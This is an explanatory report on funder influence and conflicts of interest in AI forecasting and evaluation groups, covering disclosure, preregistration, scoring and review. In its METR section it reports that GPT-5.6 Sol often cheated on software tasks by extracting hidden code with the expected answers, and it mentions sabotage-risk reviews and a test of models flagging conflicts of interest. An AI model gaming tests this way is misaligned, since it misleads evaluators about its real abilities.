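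*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Its authors estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later put the figure at 75%. A development forecast to take two years would take about 3.1 years at 65% and 2.7 years at 75%. This error may suit the group's funders, since a donor who worries about AI disasters can use an early date to persuade others to act. But the authors graded their own work and published a result that made their best-known forecast look too aggressive.

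Open Philanthropy had earlier checked a set of tournament forecasts that it had commissioned, and Prieto found no overall bias in them towards fast or slow progress. Of these three records, one was too slow, one was too fast and one was balanced. A simple preference for fast forecasts would not produce this mix, but three records are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

Errors are also hard to compare across groups that answered different questions. Suppose one group forecasts benchmark scores and another forecasts AI's share of drug sales. If benchmarks improve faster than the world adopts AI, as they often have, the first group will look too cautious and the second too bold, even if both started with the same beliefs. The comparison works only if both groups answer the same questions at about the same time.

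### How selection can look like influence

In a hypothetical example, ten groups forecast when AI will match humans at most work. Five say 2035 and five say 2055. A foundation that expects AI to reach this level early funds only the five that say 2035. The funded groups' forecasts are then 20 years earlier than the unfunded groups', although no grant has changed anyone's mind.

Now suppose that the foundation had chosen groups at random, and that each grant moved the recipient's forecast four years earlier. The average of all ten groups was 2045 before the grants, so on average the funded groups would predict 2041 and the others 2045. The money would have changed what five groups published, yet the gap would be only a fifth as large. The size of a gap therefore doesn't show whether money influenced anyone. Readers would need to know what each group had predicted before it received a grant.

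Selection can still mislead the public when every forecaster is honest. Suppose the five groups with grants can each afford to publish six reports a year, while the other five publish one each. The average date in that year's reports would be

(30 × 2035 + 5 × 2055) / 35 ≈ 2038,

seven years earlier than the average belief of the ten groups. A journalist who read all 35 reports would also think the early date had far more support than it does. After a few years, some of the unfunded groups would probably close, and young researchers would look for jobs at the funded ones.

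An old survey shows a similar pattern, though no funder chose its forecasters. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked four groups when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median was 2040 among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and between 2048 and 2050 in the other three groups. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the conference group made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and its members might be expected to favour early dates because they had chosen to work on building general intelligence. The median for the whole survey was also 2040, so readers who saw only that figure would not have known that the other three groups gave later dates.

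### Does the whole field share its assumptions?

Critics of AI forecasting say that funded groups may disagree about dates while all assuming that AI will soon transform the world. If so, comparing funded groups with each other can't reveal the bias, because they all share it.

The field's social ties make it plausible that funding ties affect AI forecasts. In the acknowledgments to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues thank Alexander Berger, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who all worked at Open Philanthropy, the survey's funder. They also thank Jaan Tallinn, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla, and Kokotajlo. They don't say how each person helped, and asking well-informed people for advice is normal. But some of the main funders and several supposedly separate forecasters helped with the same survey.

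Shared assumptions can also enter through the choice of scenarios. In the slowest of Karger and colleagues' three scenarios, by 2030 AI could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. One critic of the institute's similar scenarios thought even the slowest was extremely aggressive. The institute told Karger and colleagues' participants that reasonable people might disagree with its descriptions, but anyone who expected slower progress could only choose the slow scenario as the closest match.

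The Forecasting Research Institute revised its paper and announcement after readers objected to how it had reported its expert panel's answers, as a commenter on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledged. The institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims of imminent superintelligence, co-wrote the paper. A funder that wanted everyone to share its assumptions probably wouldn't pay for his research.

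Critics also disagree about which assumption the field shares. Some think its funders have made AI sound too powerful and too close. But one longtime critic of Open Philanthropy argued in an online discussion that around 2020 the funder expected human-level AI much too late. He said its staff expected it in about 30 years and put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, and that groups seeking money had to argue from those beliefs. Another commenter had the impression that the funder's timelines were two or three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher's.

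Others in the discussion disputed this. One said that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than its published estimate. In 2017, another had asked eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when they expected AI to arrive. Their median estimates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of these fall within three years of one another, but the full range is 55 years. A group like that could share many habits of thought and still disagree about when AI would arrive.

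If the critic is right about 2020, the funder's preferred answer has since changed, which offers another way to look for influence. Grantees who wanted to please the funder would have forecast late dates then and early dates now, changing shortly after the funder did. Independent forecasters have also moved to earlier dates as AI has improved, so detecting any influence would require frequent, dated forecasts from both groups.

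### A study that could separate influence from selection

A good study would follow forecasters from before they applied for a grant until several years afterwards. It would need:

- the same forecasting questions for everyone, asked at least once a year
- each person's employer, funders and investments in AI
- the dates and sizes of their grants
- forecasts from people whose applications failed

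Some questions should resolve within a year, so researchers can check whether funded forecasters' errors lean in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that asking the same people repeatedly also makes it easier to tell real changes of mind from noise.

A study of whether grants change forecasts needs to compare grantees with rejected applicants, because forecasts also change for other reasons. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 moved their date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076. In separate samples from the same two years, the date moved from 2058 to 2060. If a foundation had in 2017 funded the researchers who were surveyed twice, a study without a comparison group might have attributed their 14-year change to the grants.

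To find the necessary sample size, take the standard deviation of 32 points from Karger and colleagues' AI specialists. Detecting a 10-point difference in the chance people give to slow progress would require

2 × (2.8 × 32 / 10)² ≈ 161 people in each group.

The study needs fewer people if it uses each person's earlier forecast as a baseline. If forecasts before and after the grant have a correlation of 0.7, it needs about 96 funded forecasters and 96 rejected applicants. But colleagues tend to think alike, which raises the number. With five people from each organization and a modest correlation of 0.2 between colleagues' changes in forecast, the study needs about 173 people on each side, or 35 funded organizations and 35 unfunded ones. There aren't nearly that many AI forecasting groups, so the study would have to include individual grantees and researchers in related fields.

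*Value Leakage* (2026) includes a test of how AI models handle a conflict of interest when forecasting. A user tells a model they are considering investing in its developer, then asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. A low probability favours the developer. Another model checks whether the answer mentions the conflict of interest.

Researchers could adapt this for human forecasters. An AI developer and a foundation could jointly pay for a survey, and the researchers could tell each participant about one sponsor, chosen at random, before the questions and about the other afterwards. Both sponsors would be real, so the researchers wouldn't have to lie. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts would be just large enough, with about 169 people in each half. If the two halves answered differently, the sponsor's name must have influenced them, because it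 was assigned at random. But an expert who spends an hour on a survey has much less to lose than a group whose budget depends on the sponsor, so the experiment could miss the influence of the fear of losing a grant.

A funder could test that too by choosing at random among proposals it considers equally good. The winners and losers would start with similar beliefs on average, so any later difference in their forecasts would probably come from the money. But the test would take several years. Coefficient Giving's last call for forecasting proposals had the budget for roughly 10 to 100 grants, and only some of the applicants would have been close enough in quality to enter a lottery.

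It would be much easier to measure whether Coefficient Giving favors applicants who have made certain predictions, because it already knows whom it has rejected. It could give an outside researcher confidential access to its applications to compare what successful and unsuccessful applicants had predicted before they applied.

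## What do the organizations disclose, and does disclosure work?

Epoch AI discloses the amounts of the larger donations it receives but not what its clients pay. METR names many donors, mostly without amounts, and the AI Futures Project doesn't name one of its two main funders. Most of these groups have no known public rule about the shares their staff own. Medical journals and American securities regulators require much more disclosure. But experiments have found that people make too little allowance for conflicts of interest they know about, and that disclosure can make advisers more biased.

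### What each organization publishes

A dash in the table means there is no known public statement. The organization may still have an internal rule or name its funders in particular papers.

| Organization | Funders named | Amounts | Contracts listed | Staff interests | Recusal rule | Disclosure in each report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donors of $70,000 or more | Yes, except Schmidt Sciences | Yes, without fees; may omit those under $30,000 | Only the organization's own investments | – | Promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access |
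| METR | Many, but not all | Rarely | EU AI Office | Separate conflict of interest policy | None in the policy's summary | Promises to disclose remaining conflicts when it assesses a company |
| AI Futures Project | SFF, but not its major individual donor | Some, in a 2025 appeal | – | – | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving | In the funder's database | – | – | – | – |
| Metaculus | Open Philanthropy, in the funder's database | In the funder's database | One, in the funder's database | – | – | – |

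Epoch AI used to list only gifts above $100,000, according to its older funding page. Lowering the threshold has made little difference, because only three of the gifts with stated amounts are below $100,000, and they add up to $235,000, about 0.5% of the total. Readers would probably learn much more if Epoch published the fees for its contracts.

Epoch AI discloses more than it has to about gifts from donor-advised funds. For example, it names Likith Govindaiah as the source of a $400,000 gift made through such a fund. If it had named only the charity that held the account, readers would have learned almost nothing about the donor.

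METR's About page summarizes its conflict of interest policy and links to the full version. In the summary, METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. The summary doesn't specify what happens if an employee owns shares in a company that METR is assessing, whereas Apollo Research's public rule is to remove that employee from the evaluation. METR's commitment to disclose covers only assessments of companies, so it may not apply to general research papers or forecasts.

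METR warns staff in its confidentiality policy that they can easily leak information by forecasting on prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of (METR, 2026). The warning is meant to protect secrets, but it should also discourage staff from betting on inside knowledge.

The AI Futures Project discloses more about its staff's careers than about its money. It states on its website that Thomas Larsen, one of its research leads, founded an organization that campaigned for AI safety policy, and that he is the lead author of a scenario illustrating the group's recommendation to American policymakers. Readers can take those commitments into account when reading his forecasts. The site doesn't show whether Daniel Kokotajlo still owns shares in OpenAI.

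On its home page, *Advancing the science of forecasting for the public good*, the Forecasting Research Institute thanks Coefficient Giving and "other philanthropic foundations" without naming the others. It has been more precise about its expert panel, reporting in a summary of the first three surveys that 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Readers can judge from this total how much of the panel has an employer with a stake in the answers, and no individual is identified. The same method would work for shares in such companies, which university economists can also own.

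The table's entry for Metaculus relies on disclosure by its funder, Open Philanthropy. In its notice of a $100,000 contract with Metaculus, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Carl Shulman, who was not on its full-time staff, had recommended the contract. Readers who looked him up could then learn that he has also donated to Epoch and worked for Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund. Metaculus staff reviewed the notice before publication, so it isn't an outsider's account.

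### METR's note on its agreement with OpenAI

The most informative disclosure by any of these groups is probably at the top of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) said it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

In a footnote, METR added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. They informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. METR still warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". OpenAI's power over the report came from the contract, so a reader who knew only that METR takes no money from OpenAI would have missed it.

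METR was equally open about a choice that changed its result. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the software tasks, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR published three estimates of its time horizon:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |
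| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considered none of these estimates reliable. If it had published only one of them, a complete list of its donors wouldn't have helped readers see how uncertain the result was. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, and disclosed that it based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

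Developers were involved to varying degrees in METR's reports on other models, so METR labels each report "Partnership" or "No company involvement" in its public list. The labels are useful for a quick check, but readers can't tell from "Partnership" whether the developer could veto the report. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR disclosed that it had used non-public information from an earlier review as well as material that Anthropic supplied for the new one, which a short label would not show.

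### What other professions require

Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Each author lists the support for the paper and, for the previous 36 months, any grants, consulting fees, shares, patents and leadership roles. Authors also list gifts of equipment and services, which would include free AI tokens. The committee wants authors to describe the sponsor's role in the study's design, analysis and writing, and in the decision to publish. AI forecasting groups have no common form, and most don't routinely publish each author's shares and consulting work.

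NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare the funding for their paper and any related financial interests. Authors add the statement only to the final version, so that it doesn't reveal their identities to reviewers. A forecasting group that publishes a report on its own website doesn't have to follow any conference's rules. Epoch, for example, could leave out OpenAI's role when it first released its FrontierMath paper.

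The American rules for stock analysts are stricter, and they followed scandals over the kind of biased recommendations that Michaely and Womack had studied. Rule 2241 of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, requires a research report to disclose whether the analyst or a member of her household has a financial interest in the company. The report must also disclose whether her firm owns at least 1% of the company's shares, earned investment banking fees from it in the past year, or expects to seek them in the next three months. No AI forecasting group is known to disclose the contracts it hopes to win.

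Analysts' firms must also publish the share of companies they rate "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many in each group were recent banking clients. An AI evaluator could similarly report how its clients' models scored compared with everyone else's. A gap wouldn't prove bias, since the best developers may also be the most likely to hire an evaluator, but a sudden change after a contract would deserve an explanation.

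Think tanks are closer to forecasting groups, because many publish their own reports and depend on donations. Transparify, which rates think tanks' openness about funding, gives five stars, its top rating, to those that list every donor, the amount each gave and the projects it funded. A think tank can earn four stars if it groups donations into narrow bands and gets no more than 15% of its money from anonymous donors. Epoch's list of gifts would do well by this standard, but its list of contracts would not. METR would lose stars for omitting amounts. To earn four stars, the AI Futures Project would have to show that its unnamed donor gave no more than 15% of its money, which is unlikely for a donor it describes as major.

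Research institutions often go beyond disclosure. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate financial conflicts, including perceived ones. For projects with outside partners, including companies, Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) requires staff to disclose any financial interest in an organization with a stake in the project. Staff with a significant interest can't have a substantial role in negotiating, approving or conducting the project. The rule also covers interests held by near relatives. If Epoch had followed this rule, an employee with a large holding of OpenAI shares couldn't have negotiated the FrontierMath contract.

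Investigators on research funded by the US Public Health Service must update their disclosures during a project, according to Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2022). Under the federal rules, a stake of any size in a private company counts. The same rule would make sense for AI, where a few early shares in a private company can become very valuable within years.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

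Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking students to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but they got advice from other students, who had examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30.

The estimators earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more if their estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high. In half of the pairs with this conflict of interest, the estimator knew about it. The averages were as follows:

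| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00. Estimators became more suspicious and guessed $6.02 below the advice, compared with $3.35 without disclosure. This extra discount of $2.67 didn't offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose by $1.33. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

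Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, and that others may have felt they had given fair warning and no longer owed the estimators an honest answer.

A forecasting group has more to lose than a student in an experiment, because people can compare its reports with later events and with other groups' work. That should limit deliberate exaggeration, at least in forecasts that people can soon check. The estimators' problem applies more directly, because someone who learns that OpenAI paid for a benchmark still doesn't know how many points, if any, to take off OpenAI's score.

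Readers can also discount research too heavily because of who funded it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigor and funding source. Doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial, and they marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. Readers would make the same mistake if they dismissed AI forecasts because of their funding, without considering how rigorous they were.

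Sometimes disclosure has almost no effect. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (Leslie John and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial at a medical journal. Reviewers who saw authors' disclosures before judging a paper gave nearly the same ratings as reviewers who didn't. Peer reviewers are experts with time to study a paper, so a journalist with an hour to write about a new benchmark seems unlikely to make better use of a disclosure.

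A later paper, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), is more encouraging. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who had to disclose any conflict were more likely to avoid one, and they gave better advice as a result. This is perhaps the best argument for disclosure by forecasting groups, because a group that knows it will have to publish a contract's terms can refuse a veto clause before it signs.

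Cain and colleagues also reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. A forecasting group could apply this by publishing its main result next to one that the sponsor had no chance to influence.

### A model disclosure statement

In this hypothetical example, the Larch Institute has built a benchmark called LedgerBench for an AI developer, Corvid AI. Its report could include the following statement:

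> Corvid AI paid the Larch Institute $400,000 to build LedgerBench, a set of 200 accounting tasks. This was 8% of the institute's income for the year. Corvid also supplied free model use worth $60,000, and the two organizations are discussing another contract. Corvid suggested the subject. The institute's staff wrote the tasks and decided how to grade them. Corvid had ten days to read this report and remove trade secrets, and it removed one sentence about its computing costs. It had no right to block the report or change its conclusions. Corvid has had 150 of the tasks and their answers since March. No developer had seen the other 50 before the test. Corvid's model scored 64% on all 200 tasks and 58% on the 50 unseen ones. Its closest rival scored 61% on all 200 and 62% on the unseen 50. One of the five authors owns Corvid shares worth more than $10,000. She did not grade any answers. No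 other author has a financial interest in an AI developer.

The third paragraph is the most useful. Corvid leads by three points on the full benchmark but trails by four points on the tasks it hadn't seen. That four-point gap is two tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance, so a careful reader would conclude that the test doesn't show which model is better. "Corvid AI supported this work" would also be true, but it wouldn't help readers decide how much to trust the ranking.

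The percentage of income shows how much the institute depends on Corvid. Disclosing the possible second contract shows whether the institute has a reason to please the company now, and FINRA's rule does the same for banks. The institute also says what Corvid removed, because a right to edit is less worrying if the sponsor barely used it.

A forecast of when AI will match human workers can't be checked by comparing results on unseen tasks. Forecasters could instead give the dates that follow from other reasonable assumptions, much as METR did with its three ways of counting cheating. If only one assumption produces the sponsor's preferred date, readers will know to examine it.

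### What disclosure costs

Some donors want privacy for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding harassment over a controversial cause or requests for money. A group that insists on naming every donor may lose these donors and depend more on its largest funder. The AI Futures Project could keep its major donor's name private and still publish what share of its income the donor provides, and whether the donor works for an AI developer or has a large investment in one. Readers would have to trust the group's account unless an outside accountant confirmed it.

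Personal relationships are more sensitive. In an online discussion about charities' conflict policies, one participant worried about a grant whose investigator and recipient were reportedly each involved with the same person. It was unclear whether the grantmaker had known or the investigator had withdrawn. Publishing such details would expose people's private lives, and another participant pointed out that companies normally ask staff to report relationships internally, not publicly. He also thought a written policy was very weak evidence of how an organization behaves. Grantmakers and forecasting groups could address both concerns by publishing how many times a year someone withdrew from a decision, without giving names.

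Confidentiality agreements complicate disclosure further. METR classifies information by sensitivity, including its funding and its relationships with AI developers, and warns staff against confirming even that they don't have access to a model. If METR denied having access whenever that was true, people would infer from its silence that it had access. It therefore can't keep a current public list of the companies it is working with, but it can disclose the terms of that work once it publishes a report, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Groups have less excuse for agreeing to hide a sponsor after publication, as Epoch did with OpenAI.

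The paperwork is a burden for small teams, but a manageable one. Suppose a group has 30 staff who each spend half an hour a year on a form, and spends two hours on a disclosure statement for each of 25 reports. The total is

30 × 0.5 + 25 × 2 = 65 hours,

which is less than two weeks of one person's work. Negotiating better terms with a sponsor's lawyers could take much longer.

Disclosure can also hurt a group's reputation. Epoch looks more dependent on one funder than METR or the AI Futures Project does, partly because it published the amounts of its gifts. A group has little reason to accept that disadvantage if others don't disclose as much. Coefficient Giving and SFF could remove it by requiring every forecasting group they fund to publish the same information.

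## Do open data, preregistration and outside review guard against funder bias?

Open data, preregistration and outside review work best against bias in how forecasters analyse and report their results. When the AI Futures Project published the code behind *AI 2027*, two outsiders found problems, and correcting them moved the forecast's central date by more than two years. Preregistration and scoring also make it harder to slant an answer, though a question that resolves in 2050 can't be scored until then. A funder can still choose the questions and the people who answer them.

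| Where a funder could have influence | Open data and code | Preregistration | Scoring | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets funded | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Which question they answer | No help | No help | No help | Helps if reviewers see the plan early |
| What data they can see | Shows what they used | No help | No help | Helps if reviewers can ask for more |
| How they analyse the data | Helps | Helps if they haven't seen the data | Helps on questions that resolve soon | Helps if reviewers check the calculations |
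| What they publish | Little help | Reveals missing studies | No help | Little help |
| How they word it | Lets readers compare | Fixes the main result in advance | No help | Helps |

### Open code and the *AI 2027* model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model of when AI developers would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. The organization published the model's code, about 300 lines, and offered to pay people who found mistakes.

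A computational physicist examined the code in his spare time. Writing as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, he concentrated on a growth curve to which the forecasters had given a weight of roughly 40%. On this curve, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so an endless series of doublings takes

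4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, no matter how low it starts. A Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. Readers would have had trouble noticing this without the code, because the written description contained almost no equations.

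titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI tools, while one of the forecasters had estimated a speedup of only 3% to 30%. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group blamed this mostly on a bug. Fixing the bug alone moved the median date back by nine months.

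The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. It then addressed all the problems they had identified in the simpler of its two models, and a few it had found itself. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The two sides still disagreed about the curve. The AI Futures Project argued that an AI which outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. It said it should have given such growth more weight. titotal replied that many curves grow faster than exponentially. He fitted two of them to METR's data and they matched it about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

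Nothing suggests that money caused the errors, though they made the forecast too early, which might suit a donor who wants people to worry about AI. Because the code was public, readers could see that the errors needed fixing, whatever their cause.

Open code only helps if someone competent reads it. titotal had planned to ignore *AI 2027* but looked into it because it kept spreading, and he examined only one part of the supporting research. Another outsider had already run the code and switched off the strange curve, but admitted in *The practical value of flawed models* to missing several of the problems titotal found. A less famous forecast might never get this much scrutiny. Critics can also overreach. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises titotal's work but argues that in places he demanded too close a match with past data.

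### METR's correction and the limits of its public data

METR publishes its analysis code and the raw results of its time-horizon tests. On March 3, 2026, it corrected a mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

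Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's software also penalized large values of β, which made the curves too flat. This raised *h* for the strongest models and lowered it for the weakest, so progress looked somewhat faster than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent time horizons by up to 20%.

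METR didn't say who found the mistake, so open data may not have led to its discovery. But outsiders have learned things from METR's data that its chart doesn't show. For example, *How to game the METR plot* uses the published task details to show that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. The best models' gains in 2025 fell within that range.

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analyst estimated the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time at about a tenth of METR's figures. For one recent model, the estimate was about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR researchers replied that the post had misdescribed their method, and the analyst agreed. Meanwhile, a statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got figures about twice as high as METR's.

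The outside statistician suspected that the results differed partly because many tasks have only an estimated human time. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The statistician could not fully account for this uncertainty because METR had published an average time for each task but not the individual times. If skilled people can get such different answers from the same data, a sponsor could get a favorable result through the choice of method, without anyone falsifying it. Open data lets other people publish the results they get with different methods.

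Releasing every task would also damage the test, because a developer could train its models on them. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private ones alone. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR suspects the model is unusually good at the kind of task that METR had made public. Outsiders can rerun METR's statistics, but as with holdout sets, they have to trust the organization about the tasks they can't see.

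### Preregistration

If the translation forecasters in the earlier example had registered their six-year window before collecting the data, they would have had to report 2037 as their main result instead of 2030, whatever the software company preferred.

The best-known evidence that preregistration matters comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

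Registration could cause such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. Without registration, investigators could have presented those measures as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Companies sponsored or supplied medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of these still failed to show a benefit. This gives some hope that registration can protect research from its funders. But a government institute paid for the trials and was directly involved in running most of them, so companies had less control than they would over their own research.

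Kaplan and Irvin say they can't claim that registration caused the drop, because every later trial was registered and they had no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000, so some investigators may have registered years after planning their study. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out tougher comparisons in later trials as an explanation, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

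The 8% also comes from a small sample. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials across medicine, and 33 of them (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on their main outcome.

Preregistration suits AI surveys and experiments better than trend forecasts. A survey team can write its analysis plan before it collects any answers. A forecaster extrapolating the trend in METR's chart has already seen the data, so she can find a method that gives an early date and then preregister that method.

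METR could preregister its choice of models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. But METR doesn't promise to test every important model. In May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and gave limited capacity as the general reason for such gaps. If METR announced which models it would test before seeing any results, readers would know that it hadn't left out a score because of the result.

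None of the main AI forecasting groups appears to have a public rule that it must preregister every study, although individual papers may do so. Dated forecasts are more common:

| Group | What it dates and publishes | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel's forecasts, such as benchmark scores by 2030 | Against benchmark results, or by a later vote of the panel |
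| Metaculus | Combined forecasts on questions with written resolution criteria | By scoring them when the questions resolve |
| AI Futures Project | Scenarios and model estimates | Against events, as the group did itself for *AI 2027* |
| AI Impacts | Survey estimates, using nearly the same questions since 2016 | Mostly decades from now |
| METR | Measurements, with a log of corrections | By rerunning the published analysis |

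### What scoring does to an exaggerated forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that an AI model will pass a certain exam this year. If she reports 30%, her expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

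If she reports 50% to please a sponsor, it is

0.3 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

The exaggeration worsens her expected score by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 she added. Honesty always gives the best expected score under this rule, but a small exaggeration makes little difference. Adding 5 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.0025.

A sponsor can easily offer a forecaster more than a penalty like this would cost her. Suppose a tournament subtracts $10,000 times the Brier score from her prize, so that reporting 50% instead of her true estimate costs her an expected $400. If she also hopes for a $100,000 grant, exaggerating pays off as long as it raises her chance of getting the grant by more than 0.4 percentage points.

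She is also unlikely to be caught soon. The exam result will make her 50% look better than an honest 30% about three times in ten. On questions like this one, the gap between her score and an honest forecaster's averages 0.04, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. It would take

(2 × 0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 84

independent questions for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Scoring gives little protection against funder bias on a question that resolves in 2050, because no forecast can be scored until then. The sponsor can reward a forecaster this year for a slanted forecast, while a $400 penalty due in 24 years is worth about $124 today at 5% interest. She will pay that penalty only if the tournament still exists and its organizers can find her.

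The AI Futures Project hopes to make its long-range forecasts easier to test by using models that also predict nearer-term results, such as time horizons and how much AI speeds up coding. This works if rival models disagree about the next year or two, but often they don't. The outside analyst of METR's data fitted four growth curves that matched past results almost equally well. Three of them gave central dates between December 2029 and July 2032 for AI that can do tasks that would take a person 125 years. The fourth levelled off and almost never reached that ability. A forecaster could therefore choose the curve that suits her sponsor and still score well on near-term predictions, much as the stock analysts did with their one-year earnings forecasts.

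### Outside review

The protection outside review gives depends on who picks the reviewers and what they see. At a journal, the editor picks them, so the author can't choose friends. But journal reviewers usually see a study only after it is finished, when it is too late to change the questions, and they seldom rerun the code. Review can also take months, during which several new AI models may come out. When the AI Futures Project built its forecast on METR's first time-horizon report, no journal had reviewed the report and nobody had replicated it, as titotal noted.

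Authors who pick their own reviewers can get comments much faster. The *AI 2027* team said that "hundreds" of people had reviewed its text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts of it. The reviewers still missed the bug, perhaps because most of them read the story and didn't check the 300 lines of code. Readers can learn little from a long list of reviewers unless they know what each person checked.

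Paying reviewers gives them time to check properly, but a reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The AI Futures Project's bounties avoid this problem because they reward people for finding mistakes, and anyone can apply. But $500 is very little for titotal's critique, which was almost as long as the document it criticized, and a bounty that small mostly rewards people who would have done the work anyway.

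An author can also change a document after a reviewer has approved it. METR (2026) guarded against this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It reviewed the February version and a revised March version separately, and promised another review if the final public text changed in ways that affected its opinion. A forecasting group could ask its reviewers to do the same.

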